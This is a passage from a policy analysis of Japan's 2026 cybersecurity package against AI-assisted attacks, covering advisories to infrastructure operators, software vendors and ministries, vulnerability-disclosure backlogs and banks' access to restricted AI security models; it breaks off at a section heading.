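The LDP annex is more specific about Japan AISI, listing the evaluation of frontier models, the writing of safety guidelines and cooperation with sister institutes abroad. The annex's measure on cyber response concerned the defence ministry's ability to defend against attacks with the help of AI. The package instead uses a broader term, "response capability", which also appears in the short Japanese name of the active cyber defense law. On paper, that term could cover the police and the NCO as well as the armed forces.

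Access to restricted models has no separate heading, although the LDP had asked for a project on it. The closest heading is cooperation with foreign governments and technology firms.

### Money, deadlines and targets

Neither the government's summary of the package nor Jiji's reports of 18 May include a budget figure. But the government put the cost of the package it announced in November at $63 million, according to Ofonagoro (2026) in *Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks*.

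The advisory treated security as a necessary investment that operators' management should make as part of managing risk, which meant that operators would pay for it themselves. A large bank can afford this and has an obvious interest in doing it, but a municipal waterworks has to raise the money through charges or local taxes. The LDP document recognised the problem but postponed it by proposing that government and industry study how to keep paying for cybersecurity in the medium and long term.

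The summary contained no deadlines. Operators were to apply patches "promptly", according to their own assessment of the risk. Ten days after the package, the transport ministry's slides for its own sectors still gave no deadline in days. The slides listed basic precautions as examples for each organisation to adapt to its circumstances.

This vagueness can be defended, because a rule requiring every serious flaw to be closed within three days would push a railway to install untested updates on the computers that control its trains. The right interval also differs between a booking website and a signalling system. But a supervisor can't measure compliance with "promptly". A hospital that patches after two weeks and one that patches after three months can both believe they have complied. The summary provides for checks on how far operators and government bodies have carried out the measures,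 but sets no date or standard for passing.

The summary also did not name any companies. The action plan for critical infrastructure had never named the individual operators it covered. Shimizu and Ishikawa list this among the known weaknesses of the old system, because the government could not properly evaluate the operators' progress without specifying who they were. Under the Unified Standard adopted in July, ministries are to draw up lists of individual operators.

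The wording of the operator advisory is consistent with all this. In the NCO's text, its opening appeal ends with *onegai shimasu*, the ordinary Japanese formula for a polite request. In May, the package could give operators a common description of the threat, a list of things to do and a sign that the prime minister was interested. That sign probably had some effect, since companies in Japan pay close attention to the ministry that regulates them, but the documents don't show how much.

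### How people received it

The first news reports mostly described the package. Sakamaki (2026), in *Japan issues cybersecurity measures in response to Mythos, frontier AI threats*, emphasised that the government wanted operators, agencies and vendors to use advanced AI tools in their own defence. Jiji focused on the 15 sectors and the request to software companies.

In an interview published on 19 May, Taira supported a strong government response but said it could not succeed without the big American technology companies (Jiji Press, *Japan’s Mythos Response “Must Involve Big Tech”*, 2026).

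Sakamoto's survey came out on 21 May, but its chronology stops on the day of the order, so it does not assess the package. It does show what a well-informed adviser to Japanese companies expected of any such plan. He thought that no decisive countermeasure existed and that companies needed to change their attitude and act faster. In his view, good security still meant knowing which systems they had and which open-source components those systems contained, deciding beforehand which to patch first, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeded. When a flaw was public but had no patch, he thought companies could do little except filter suspicious traffic, disconnect the system or wait for one.

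Much of the official advice of 18 May also consisted of familiar precautions. If Sakamoto was right that no others were available, the lack of novelty was not a flaw. But companies had heard most of this advice before, and many had not followed it when attackers were slower.

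## What infrastructure operators were asked to do

The operator advisory of 18 May makes three requests. Top managers should take charge of security, and operators should carry out basic measures reliably and prepare to handle many vulnerabilities at once. The text is short, and the transport ministry soon had to explain parts of it to the industries it supervises.

### Who received the advisory

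The National Cybersecurity Office defined the addressees in a footnote. They include operators in the 15 critical infrastructure sectors, along with their associations and local governments. The office went beyond those sectors by adding the defence industry and companies that the government has designated under the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022, which regulates how providers of essential services buy and maintain important equipment.

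The Cabinet Office counts 15 kinds of business under the Act, including electricity, gas and water, but these differ slightly from the 15 critical infrastructure sectors. Postal services, for example, come under the Act, but the government decided only in July to add them to the critical infrastructure sectors, and they were due to join in October. Shimizu and Ishikawa list such mismatches among the old system's known weaknesses because they left some companies that mattered to economic security outside the arrangements for protecting critical infrastructure. The footnote included those companies before the government had aligned the two lists.

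A week later the transport ministry sent the advisory to prefectural governors, the water utilities it licenses and bulk water suppliers. It also asked prefectures and cities to remind owners of private water systems about the security rules that already applied to them.

### Top management

The NCO wanted top managers to decide how to treat cyber risks, assign money and staff, check that the work gets done and deal with problems. The other two requests would achieve little without the managers, because an engineer can't usually stop trains for an update or hire a second administrator for a hospital.

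In a supplement for water utilities, the transport ministry reminded managers that they could be liable for damages if they approve security arrangements that are inadequate for the organisation's size and business, and the organisation suffers a loss as a result. They could also be liable if the arrangements are adequate but nobody follows them, and managers who knew or should have known let this continue for a long time. Outsiders, such as customers whose data leaked, may also have a claim if the managers acted in bad faith or with gross negligence. However, the passage refers to losses suffered by a company, and most Japanese waterworks belong to municipalities, so it probably matters more to a railway's directors than to the head of a town waterworks.

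In October, five months after the advisory, the NCO responded to a series of data leaks by telling organisations that security was no longer a problem for the IT department alone, according to INTERNET Watch.

### The nine basic measures

In its second request, the NCO listed nine basic measures and said ministries would check on them. It cited the UK AISI, which had stressed regular updates, access control and logging in its evaluation of Mythos Preview. The advisory only names the measures, but the transport ministry's slides of 28 May give a purpose and examples for each.

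| Measure | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Asset management | Know what needs protection | Inventory, network diagrams, checks for unapproved devices |
| Risk assessment | Decide which risks to treat first | Analysis of likely harm, ranking, regular reviews |
| Vulnerability management | Remove weak points | Collecting news of flaws, regular scans, prompt patches, replacing equipment |
| Accounts and access control | Keep out unauthorised users | As few users and privileges as possible, multi-factor authentication |
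| Monitoring and analysis | Notice intruders early | Log analysis, response to alerts, constant monitoring |
| Backups | Restore systems quickly | Regular copies stored separately, practice restorations |
| Continuity planning | Avoid or shorten an outage | Plans that cover cyberattacks as well as disasters, substitute methods, order of restoration |
| Incident response and recovery | Limit the damage and prevent a repeat | Procedures for informing management, cutting connections, finding the cause |
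| Supplier checks | Reduce risks from other companies | Security terms in contracts, audits |

Several of these measures depend on the inventory. Without one, a utility can't tell which machines need a patch for a faulty program, or whether a newly connected device belongs on its network. Backups need separate storage because ransomware can encrypt any copy it can reach from the infected network.

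In its supplement, the transport ministry told waterworks to include cyberattacks in their contingency plan for the first response, their business continuity plan for keeping the service going, and their recovery plan for returning to normal.

Waterworks already had to do some of this under a ministerial ordinance, which requires them to take the necessary steps to secure the computers that run their facilities. The advisory gave them a clearer idea of what those steps might be, without creating a new duty.

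### Isolation and recovery

Isolation means cutting a system's connections to outside networks while keeping the service running. Recovery means restoring compromised systems while they are still cut off. The NCO took both ideas from CI Fortify, guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced on 5 May. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), an intelligence agency that also handles cybersecurity, had used the same name for its own recommendations the previous October.

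CISA's main concern was geopolitical conflict. It told operators to assume that telecommunications, the internet and vendors would be unreliable, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026). It also told them to assume that attackers already had some access to their operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that control physical equipment.

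A waterworks following the American guidance would first identify the customers it can't cut off, such as hospitals, and decide the minimum amount of water they need. It would then work out which pumps, controllers and computers it needs to supply that amount, and what those machines depend on. It would rewrite its procedures so it could operate safely for weeks or months without outside connections. It would also follow official warnings and arrange a backup way to receive them.

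To prepare for recovery, the utility would document its control systems, back up their settings, and practise replacing equipment and running the plant by hand. It would also look for hidden obstacles to restarting while isolated, such as pump software that has to contact a licence server on the internet before it starts. CISA therefore wanted operators to discuss such dependencies with their vendors, and vendors to remove them, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

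In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its foreign partners explained how to isolate systems in stages. In their example, a fictional electricity transmission company first blocks remote workers from its control systems, then blocks remote access from its own offices. It next cuts the connections between its office and control networks, then the less important links to other operators' control systems, and finally isolates its vital systems completely. The company decides in advance what will trigger each stage.

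The Australian agency also recommended that operators test isolating all vital systems, because testing only some can miss a shared dependency. For example, control computers might rely on the office network for user logins or the correct time. The agency also advised keeping a paper copy of the plan.

Isolation conflicts with another part of the Japanese advisory, in which the NCO asked operators to install patches faster. An isolated system can miss patches, as the Australian guide acknowledges. Staff can bring updates in on a USB drive, but the drive may carry malware, and the computer that scans it may also have missed updates. An operator therefore needs a tested way to bring in patches before it cuts the connection.

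Some services also can't run in isolation. A bank that disconnects from the internet can't process most payments, though a waterworks can still pump water. For services that must stay online, the Australian agency recommended stronger protection at the edge of the control network and the ability to rebuild vital systems quickly. In its advisory, the NCO called isolation and recovery important but did not adopt CISA's target of weeks to months.

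### The recommended extras

The NCO asked operators to carry out the basic measures but only recommended that they consider and adopt some further ones.

A zero-trust system continuously checks every access attempt, even from inside the organisation's own network. In older designs, someone who gets past the outer firewall can often move around freely. Suppose an attacker steals a waterworks clerk's password. Under zero trust, the password might open the clerk's email but not the pump controls, because the system would check the user and device again and find that the clerk isn't allowed to use the controls. This makes the later stages of an attack harder, and Sasaki thought those were the stages AI would help attackers scale up. But moving an old network to zero trust is a large project, and some old equipment can't perform the checks.

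The NCO also recommended threat hunting, in which specialists assume an intruder is already inside and look for traces that ordinary defences have missed. In July, the government adopted a policy to support such early detection, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Adopts Cybersecurity Policy for Early Threat Detection* (2026). Threat hunting requires good logs, so it makes little sense for an operator that has neglected basic monitoring.

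High-performance AI could help operators detect attacks, respond to them and find flaws in their own systems. The NCO warned operators to manage the risks that information could leak or that an AI company could use it for training without their intending it. For instance, a power company that gives an AI service its network diagrams is sharing information that would be useful to an attacker.

For training, the NCO suggested CYDER, a practical cyber defence exercise run by the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, and an IPA programme that trains key security staff for industry. This was the least demanding part of the advisory, since the NCO only asked operators to consider using them.

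### How a report travels

The NCO asked operators to report warning signs as well as attacks. For example, if a water utility noticed that someone had logged in to its monitoring system from an unknown address at night, it would inform the transport ministry even before knowing whether this was an attack. It would do so under an April 2026 notice on failures of waterworks' information systems, and the ministry's head office would then contact the NCO.

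The NCO also asked operators to consult the police, since an incident may require a response in the physical world. Defence manufacturers do not belong to the 15 sectors' information-sharing groups (CEPTOARs) and presumably report through the defence ministry, which helped issue the advisory.

The NCO then compares reports from different sectors. If an airport and a telecoms carrier both report the same address, the office may recognise a campaign that no single ministry could see.

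A utility's warning to another sector goes first to the utility's own ministry, then to the NCO, the other sector's ministry, that sector's CEPTOAR and finally its operators. If each of these five steps took two hours, the warning would arrive ten hours after the utility reported it, nearly as long as Mythos Preview needed to build eight Firefox exploits. The system is therefore more useful against intruders who move through an industry over days or weeks than against a fast attack on many operators at once. In an emergency, the direct contacts between operators and the NCO matter more.

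On 1 October, companies designated under the Economic Security Promotion Act became legally required to report certain intrusions, and the Cabinet Office and seven ministries published a guide to the requirement.

### Forty flaws in one week

The third request concerns the large number of patches that the government expected. The NCO asked operators to review known flaws they had left open, actively look for information on new ones, and promptly patch them or otherwise reduce the risk. If too many patches arrived at once, operators were to rank them by the severity of the flaws, the risk of exploitation and the effect on service.

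A hypothetical city waterworks has two IT employees and a contractor who maintains its pumping stations through a remote connection. In one week it learns of 40 flaws. Its inventory shows that nine are in software it doesn't use, so 31 remain. The employees score each remaining flaw from one to three on severity, likelihood of exploitation and effect on the water supply, then multiply the three scores. The official documents prescribe no such formula, and another utility might simply sort flaws into high, medium and low.

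| Flaws | Affected system | Severity | Likelihood | Effect on service | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Contractor's remote-access gateway | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | Patch tonight |
| 3 | Pump-control computers | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 | Shield now, patch at maintenance in three weeks |
| 1 | Old pump controller with no patch | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 | Disconnect now, replace later |
| 6 | Billing system and website | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | Test, then patch within two days |
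| 8 | Office laptops | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | Patch automatically overnight |
| 11 | Printers and meeting-room screens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Leave until the quarterly update |
| 9 | Software not in use | – | – | – | – | Record and close |

The waterworks patches 16 flaws within two days, shields four and leaves 11 open for now. It patches the laptops before the billing system, even though they have a lower score, because their updates install automatically and a failed laptop doesn't stop much work.

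The pump-control computers are harder to patch. Installing the available patches means restarting machines that control the water supply, and nobody has tested the patches with the pumps. The employees therefore keep the contractor's connection closed except during supervised work and put a filter in front of the computers. Sakamoto calls this kind of filter virtual patching, in which a firewall blocks traffic that matches the pattern of a particular attack. The employees still plan to install the real patch as scheduled, because the flaw remains and an attacker may find a way past the filter.

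The old controller will never receive a patch, so the employees disconnect it. Someone drives to the station to read the gauges until the city can replace the controller.

The transport ministry gives utilities four ways to respond to a risk: reduce it, avoid it, transfer or share it, or accept it. Patches and filters reduce the risk. Disconnecting the controller avoids the risk of an attack over the network, and leaving the printers until the quarterly update means accepting a small risk. Insurance would transfer part of the cost of an attack but would not keep the water running.

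The likelihood ratings are the weakest part of the calculation because Mythos Preview's results with Windows flaws cast doubt on such ratings. A low rating is therefore weak evidence that a flaw is safe. If the employees give every flaw three points for likelihood, the pump-control flaws rise from 18 to 27 and tie with the gateway for the highest score, but the printers rise only from one to three. An operator that distrusts the likelihood ratings can still rank its flaws reasonably well by the damage they could do.

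The points in the column for the effect on service can also be wrong. A flaw in an office laptop should get one point only if nobody can reach the pumps from that laptop. If someone can, the flaw should get three points, which raises its overall score from six to 18. The two employees need an accurate network diagram to know which is right.

Accepted risks also accumulate. If the utility leaves 11 flaws open every week, it will have 143 after 13 weeks. A strong model may be able to combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which is one reason to recheck the old ones.

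### Old advice and faster attackers

A security manager would have recognised almost everything in the advisory except isolation. In March 2026, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, IPA used the subtitle of its *情報セキュリティ 10大脅威 2026 解説書［組織編］* (2026) to call on organisations to do the obvious things reliably.

Sakamoto considered the essential measures unchanged but still saw some value in the advice. Although he accepted that attackers had the advantage, he expected steady, unglamorous work to be the most effective defence.

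Good technical reasons support his view. The Windows exploits that Mythos Preview built in June helped only someone who already had an account on the machine, so strict account control would still have made an attack harder. A separate backup is useful whether a human or a model found the way in. Access control and monitoring also work against undiscovered flaws, for which no patch can exist.

There is less direct evidence for the basic measures. The UK AISI's April tests showed that a capable model can take over a weak network, but the test networks had no active defenders, so the tests did not measure how much each precaution would have helped. The case for the measures rests mostly on how attacks work and on experience with human attackers.

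The advice to take these measures hasn't changed much, but faster attacks make it far more expensive to follow properly. Sakamoto thought attackers might strike within tens of minutes, before a company could react to a flaw it had just noticed. A company that monitors its systems by reading its logs every Monday would find such an attacker days too late. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees before accounting for holidays and illness.

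The objection is therefore right about the advisory's content, but it is a weak reason to ignore the advisory. It is strongest as a criticism of the government, which did little in May to address the reasons companies had not followed the same advice before.

### Small operators and old control systems

The waterworks in the example has two IT employees, too few to watch its systems day and night, hunt for threats and redesign its network. It can still take some cheap, useful steps, such as removing control equipment from the open internet, requiring a second proof of identity for remote access, keeping a backup offline and writing down who may disconnect a pumping station.

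Recent attacks in the US suggest that operators should start with equipment exposed to the internet, which attackers can exploit without an AI model like Mythos. According to TECH+'s *米国の水道インフラ100件超がサイバー攻撃の標的に、7月だけで* (2026), more than 100 attacks hit US water and sewage systems in July 2026, many aimed at control devices that anyone could reach over the internet. Crowell & Moring noted that six US agencies had confirmed in April that Iranian attackers were exploiting such devices and had disrupted some operations.

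The transport ministry made some allowance for small utilities. An organisation that lacks one of the security roles in the guidelines can give the work to whoever has a similar job. For outside help, the ministry pointed to IPA's list of security companies that meet official standards and a Digital Agency guide on choosing a suitable vulnerability test. It also suggested using software vendors that check their products for vulnerabilities with high-performance AI. That could save a small utility a lot of work, but only if its current vendor already does this or when it next buys software.

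Old control systems are a problem for large operators too. The transport ministry warned that even closed networks, which have no connection to the internet, were not necessarily safe. A contractor's laptop or a USB drive can carry malware into them. Draft government guidelines in August also cautioned against "overconfidence" in closed networks and unusual technical specifications, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Shows Steps to Protect Infrastructure from Cyberattacks* (2026). An obscure design is less of an obstacle to attackers with an AI model that can read unfamiliar code quickly.

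An operator that can't patch an old controller can still restrict who and what can reach it, keep spare parts and practise working without it. Working manually may be feasible at a small plant with a few pumps, but it is much harder for a utility that runs dozens of unstaffed stations from one control room, because the utility would need enough people to visit them all.

Small operators could do more if they shared specialists. In the United States, a new group is helping water utilities in 26 states get free cybersecurity support (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). The May package did not include such pooling, but the government's July annual plan promotes shared staff, know-how and systems for local governments, small companies, medical institutions and universities, Shimizu and Ishikawa report.

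## What software vendors and government bodies were asked to do

Operators depend on vendors to patch nearly all their software. The waterworks with the old pump controller, for example, had to disconnect it because nobody would ever patch it. The government sent vendors a separate advisory on 18 May, and sent a third to its own ministries and agencies.

### The advisory to vendors

According to the health ministry's slides on the vendor advisory, vendors should reduce the number of flaws in software before releasing it. After release, they should look for flaws in the products their customers already use, and write and deliver patches early. The government wanted them to use high-performance AI for this work.

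Removing flaws before release leaves much less work for everyone else. If a vendor finds a flaw in a new version of its patient-record software the week before launch, a programmer corrects it and hospitals don't have to do anything, whereas a year later every hospital would have to test and install a patch. But better checks before release don't fix flaws in software that operators bought years ago.

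The electronics company NEC (2026) says it has tried to build security in from the start for more than 20 years. It puts a person in charge of security in each business division and applies security checks at every stage of development, using a list of about 400 items. A central system tracks the answers so that staff can order corrections. Even so, three of the vulnerability notices published in Japan between April and June 2026 concerned NEC's Aterm routers. The routers may be older, but a long checklist doesn't catch everything, and an AI model that reads the code itself might find some of what it misses.

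AI can also put flaws into new software. Kawaguchi (2026), an analyst at IPA, pointed out in his slides *大量パッチ時代の脆弱性対応* that vendors' programmers now routinely use AI to write code. The AI may repeat insecure patterns it learned from old programs, or bring in open-source components whose origins are unclear. A vendor can then lose track of what its product contains, and may not know that its customers are affected if someone finds a flaw in one of those components.

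### Which vendors, and what compels them

The government's summary addresses "software vendors" without defining the term. Jiji Press described them as companies that sell software, which would cover the maker of a hospital's patient-record program. It is less clear whether the term covers system integrators, the contractors that build and maintain computer systems for Japanese organisations, often by combining other companies' products. Volunteers who maintain open-source software do not sell it, so the term presumably does not cover them.

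Nothing in the summary compels a vendor to act. It provides for checks on operators and government bodies, but none on vendors.

Vendors pay to write patches, but their customers suffer most of the damage when a patch comes late. Customers can partly correct this through contracts, and the operator advisory included a request that they manage the risks from their suppliers. A large bank can demand that a vendor fix serious flaws within a fixed number of days, but a small waterworks that buys one pump-control system every 15 years has much less influence.

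Even willing vendors may not have enough staff. Kawaguchi described a serious shortage in Japanese vendors' product security teams, which receive reports of flaws and organise the response. AI can speed up parts of this work, but if a model finds 30 flaws in a night, a team of three people then has 30 patches to test.

### How Japan handles a reported flaw

Japan has had a public scheme for reporting security flaws, the Information Security Early Warning Partnership, since July 2004. It is based on a notice from the economy ministry, but Kawaguchi described it as a voluntary arrangement between government and industry, not a statutory system. It covers ordinary software, control equipment and internet-connected devices. IPA runs it with JPCERT/CC, a coordination centre that also exchanges information about flaws with foreign counterparts.

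If a researcher finds a flaw in a Japanese hospital's imaging software and reports it to IPA, IPA checks that the report falls within the scheme. JPCERT/CC then contacts the developer, which investigates and prepares a patch or workaround. When the remedy is ready, IPA and JPCERT/CC publish it together with the flaw on their website, Japan Vulnerability Notes (JVN). The hospital normally hears nothing until then, because a public warning would also inform attackers.

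If a developer never answers, IPA and JPCERT/CC publish its name to ask for help in finding it, and after three months they add the product's name and version. If that fails, a committee of independent experts decides whether to publish the flaw without the developer's cooperation. The two organisations have listed 251 such cases since 2011 and still had no contact with the developer in 160 of them in June 2026, according to their report for April to June 2026, *ソフトウェア等の脆弱性関連情報に関する届出状況*. Some of these developers may no longer exist, so their customers may never get a patch.

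The scheme normally keeps flaws confidential until publication, but since April 2018 it has been able to tell infrastructure operators about them earlier. By the end of June it had done so 101 times, 56 for the electricity industry and 45 for government bodies, but never for hospitals, railways or waterworks. Operators in those sectors may still hear early from their vendors.

### More reports than the scheme can close

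Reports about software products nearly tripled in a year, from 63 in April–June 2025 to 182 in the same months of 2026. The table uses the two organisations' figures, with the number of closed cases calculated from their running totals.

| Quarter | New reports on software | Of these, accepted reports on open-source software | Cases closed | Cases still open at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 126 | 18 | 61 | 2,413 |
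| October–December 2025 | 163 | 17 | 110 | 2,466 |
| January–March 2026 | 141 | 36 | 77 | 2,530 |
| April–June 2026 | 182 | 79 | 63 | 2,649 |

Mythos cannot have caused the whole rise, because reports had already doubled by September 2025, seven months before Anthropic announced the model. IPA and JPCERT/CC did not say how many of the finders had used AI. But almost all of the increase in the spring of 2026 came from open-source software, whose code anyone can give to a model. One would expect this if more people were searching with AI, but it doesn't prove that they were.

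Over the four quarters, the scheme received 612 reports and closed 311 cases. At that pace, it would need about eight and a half years to clear the open cases, even with no new reports. Some of them are probably dormant, including the 160 with missing developers, so the active queue is shorter than the total. The queue is still growing, and it grew fastest in the latest quarter.

So far the extra reports do not seem to be mostly invalid. During the quarter, IPA rejected only two of the 182 new reports as outside the scheme, and developers dismissed only one case, new or old, as not being a flaw. The share found invalid could rise, because developers hadn't finished examining most of the new reports. Of the 54 flaws published in the quarter, developers had reported 11 in their own products. That number should go up if vendors follow the advisory and search their own code, though they can also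 fix flaws without going through IPA.

Two months after the advisory, Kawaguchi argued, as his personal opinion, that there were now too many reports for people to sort by hand, and that IPA and JPCERT/CC might stop functioning under the load. The June figures show that the scheme was slow and falling further behind, but had not broken down. The active cyber defense law also makes IPA responsible for organising and analysing information that the government collects.

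He also worried that researchers with the best models would probably start with products popular in America and Europe, and that Japanese products might have to wait. Attackers targeting a Japanese hospital would have no reason to follow the same order. Kawaguchi therefore suggested choosing software for testing by its market share and influence in Japan, and working with the system integrators who know where it is installed. He wanted each sector to concentrate on its most dangerous flaws and agree not to demand perfection.

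This would take some pressure off IPA but move difficult decisions to the sectors. A railway association may know which system failures would stop trains, but it also needs good information about each flaw to rank the flaws. Kawaguchi himself doubted that many users could rank them without help.

### Disclosure periods

IPA and JPCERT/CC measure their speed by the share of flaws they publish within 45 days of accepting a report. Between April and June, they published 54 flaws, 16 of them (30%) within 45 days. The long-run share is 28%, and a quarter of all flaws published through the scheme took more than 300 days.

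Keeping a flaw private for a long time used to be fairly safe, because someone else was unlikely to find it in the meantime. That is less safe to assume if many people use similar models to search the same program. If a flaw stays private for 300 days, others now have 300 days to find it with increasingly capable models. The early exploit for the Linux flaw Dirty Frag in May showed how secrecy can fail.

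Shortening the period before IPA publishes a flaw would leave some developers too little time to test their patches. If IPA published every flaw after 14 days, a developer that needed 30 days to test a patch for a pump controller would have to either release it before finishing the tests or leave its customers exposed to a publicly known flaw.

The time after publication has shrunk as well. According to Kawaguchi, users once had between a few days and several weeks before attack code circulated, but this interval had "effectively vanished" because AI could work backwards from the published information. He gave no measurements. Experiments in which Mythos Preview built Firefox exploits within hours support his claim for some flaws, but not for all.

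Vendors and officials can still give users time to prepare without revealing the flaw. On 21 October 2026, IPA asked organisations to get ready for an upcoming security release of PHP, a programming language that many websites use. It published the full alert, *PHPの脆弱性対策について* (2026), the next day, after the release was out. A day is enough for an administrator to find the servers that run PHP and arrange for someone to work late. The notice helps less when PHP is inside another company's product, because the customer also has to wait for that company. IPA told organisations to check with the makers of such products.

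The Financial Services Agency and the Bank of Japan warned banks on 22 May that flaws and patches might come in a concentrated burst. A vendor that delivers each patch as early as possible, as the advisory asks, could make the burst worse for a customer with 20 vendors. IPA's study group on vulnerability handling had recognised in March that developers and users needed to work together, and its report led to separate guides for each group.

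During a later surge of cyberattacks, the Japanese government decided to ask American AI companies for early access to information about software flaws, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data from US AI firms*. These companies know of many flaws before anyone in Japan does.

### What government bodies had to do

The government was firmer with its own organisations. The advisory told the head of each one to take the lead and make sure staff carried out the measures thoroughly. The measures were nearly the same as those for operators. But government bodies already had their own security standard in May, so officials could check a ministry against existing rules. The Unified Standard for critical infrastructure was still a draft.

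The advisory also asked government bodies to redesign how they manage patches. For example, a ministry might run an online application system under a contract that schedules maintenance for the last Sunday of each month. If a vendor releases an urgent patch on the 2nd, the contractor might take four days to assess it, and two officials might take three more to approve the work. The patch would then wait until the maintenance window on the 28th, leaving the system exposed for 26 days even though the staff followed every rule.

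To redesign this process, the ministry would decide in advance which flaws count as urgent and let one named official approve those patches, at night if needed. It would pay the contractor to be on call and to keep a copy of the system for testing. It might then install the patch on the 4th. It would also need a fallback for the two remaining days, such as switching off the vulnerable function. Most of the time saved would come from the contract and the approval procedure, which explains why the government wanted leaders involved. The ministry would also have to find money for the on-call service.

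### Audits

To check compliance, each government body audits itself and the NCO audits it from outside. A ministry's own auditors know its systems and can check them often, but they may hesitate to embarrass their superiors. The NCO's auditors are more independent and can compare ministries, although a small office can't examine every system closely. The government wanted these audits to be flexible and quick, which makes sense because an audit that found no open flaws in April may be out of date by June.

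An audit mostly checks whether an organisation has followed its standard, so it can miss an intruder who entered before the patch. The July policy on threat hunting partly fills this gap, since it covers government bodies as well as infrastructure operators. Shimizu and Ishikawa report that, under the policy, the government will offer both groups training, practical exercises and analysis of attackers' methods.

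As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published any results from the package's audits. Its annual cybersecurity report came out on 31 July, but its evaluation covers the fiscal year that ended in March, seven weeks before the package existed. If the government keeps to that timetable, the first annual evaluation to include the package will come in the summer of 2027.

Outsiders therefore can't tell how many ministries have changed their patching procedures. SecurityWeek's *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks* (2026) reports that attackers broke into government agencies as well as companies in the autumn. Those breaches alone do not prove the agencies had ignored the advisory, because an organisation can patch promptly and still lose data through a stolen password or a careless contractor.

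## Access to restricted AI models for Japanese defenders

The government wanted vendors and operators to use high-performance AI, but American companies controlled the strongest models. When the ministries adopted the package on 18 May, no Japanese company was publicly known to have access to Mythos Preview. By 24 June, Japanese banks could use or expected to use products from three American companies, and a US government order had already interrupted access to one of those products.

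### From request to access

Japan's three largest banks, known as the megabanks, were the first in Japan to ask for access to Mythos. Officials from MUFG Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation and Mizuho Bank met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Tokyo on 12 May, and the American side indicated that it would consider their request favourably, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. The Japanese government had made the same request on the banks' behalf.

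The next day a source said the megabanks could expect access to Mythos in about two weeks, according to Reuters' *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026). Several American banks already had the model. The business daily Nikkei reported that the megabanks would be the first Japanese companies to get it, according to Reuters' *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month* (2026). The news agency Kyodo reported that the Japanese government was also negotiating with Anthropic for its own access, partly to gain expertise in AI development, according to VOI's *Japan Seeks Access to Anthropic AI*.

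On 22 May Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama said Bessent had told her of plans to give the Japanese government and companies access within two weeks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic* (2026). The two weeks ran from their meeting on 12 May and ended on 26 May without an announcement. Three days later Katayama said that two weeks sometimes turns into four. She thought the US government might still be deciding how to handle an executive order and Mythos's relationship with the Department of War, according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript.

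OpenAI was quicker to provide access. It developed GPT-5.5-Cyber for security work such as sorting reported flaws, analysing malware and working out how a program functions without its source code. IPA reports that OpenAI gives this model only to vetted organisations that pass strict identity checks and secure their accounts. On 29 May Katayama met Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, and announced that certain Japanese financial institutions had access under a memorandum.

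On 2 June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos, adding to the roughly 50 that already had it, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. Katayama said the Japanese government and several financial institutions were among the new organisations. Hisashi Matsumoto, then digital minister, confirmed the government's access the next day and said he would build it into Project YATA-Shield, according to PulseAugur's *Japan's government gains access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI*. "The fact that the door has opened is a major step forward," he told reporters, quoted in Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026).

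### Who got access, and on what terms

Google made the third offer on 24 June. Its tool CodeMender finds flaws, writes patches and automates the rest of the repair. The table shows what officials disclosed about each offer.

| Product | Announced in Japan | Recipients | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-Cyber (OpenAI) | 29 May | Certain financial institutions | Memorandum, coordination with the US government, identity checks |
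| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 2 June | The government and some financial institutions | Private contracts for the banks, no published price |
| CodeMender (Google) | 24 June | The three megabanks | Google does not store customer data or train on it |

Katayama would not name the institutions that received Mythos or say how many there were, because each had its own contract. She also declined to say whether they included the megabanks, though the press had been naming them for three weeks. According to the Financial Services Agency's transcript, she said there was "no such payment on our part", but she may have meant only her own ministry and agency. PulseAugur reports that Matsumoto refused to disclose the value of the government's dealings with Anthropic when reporters asked.

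Even less is known about what operators outside finance received. Katayama said Japan had mentioned other critical infrastructure in its talks with the Americans, but the government did not disclose whether any power company, waterworks or hospital had access. Taira, the ruling party's cybersecurity chief, met Anthropic executives on 3 June and then urged the government to consider extending the technology to all critical infrastructure. The only publicly confirmed recipients in Japan were the government itself and operators in finance, one of the package's 15 sectors.

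### What the banks would do with the models

Katayama expected specialists to do most of the practical work, because few companies other than Microsoft or Apple could do all the testing themselves. Japanese banks buy much of their software from vendors and keep many systems on their own premises.

Suppose a bank wants to check the program that processes its transfers. The program's vendor copies the source code to an isolated machine, where the model can search for flaws without touching real accounts. The model finds 12 possible flaws. The vendor's engineers confirm nine, then write and test patches, which the bank installs. Two regional banks that use the same program can install the patches too, although neither has access to the model.

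Katayama hoped that vendors would take what they learned at one large institution to others, and that the banks would share their findings through the working group on AI threats, which she called a Japanese version of Glasswing. The National Cybersecurity Office also planned to work with IT companies on repairs. But when a reporter asked how the lessons would reach power companies and hospitals, she could not promise that they would, because those sectors did not have the same relationships with the AI companies. A waterworks would benefit only if its own vendor took part or used some of the same components.

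The work also requires a bank to show an outside company its source code, which could help an attacker. Katayama said this had been a major concern in finance. According to the Financial Services Agency's transcript, she said some AI companies' terms let them store customer data temporarily, whereas Google ran data centres in Japan and the banks would not have to send their code abroad.

### The suspension in June

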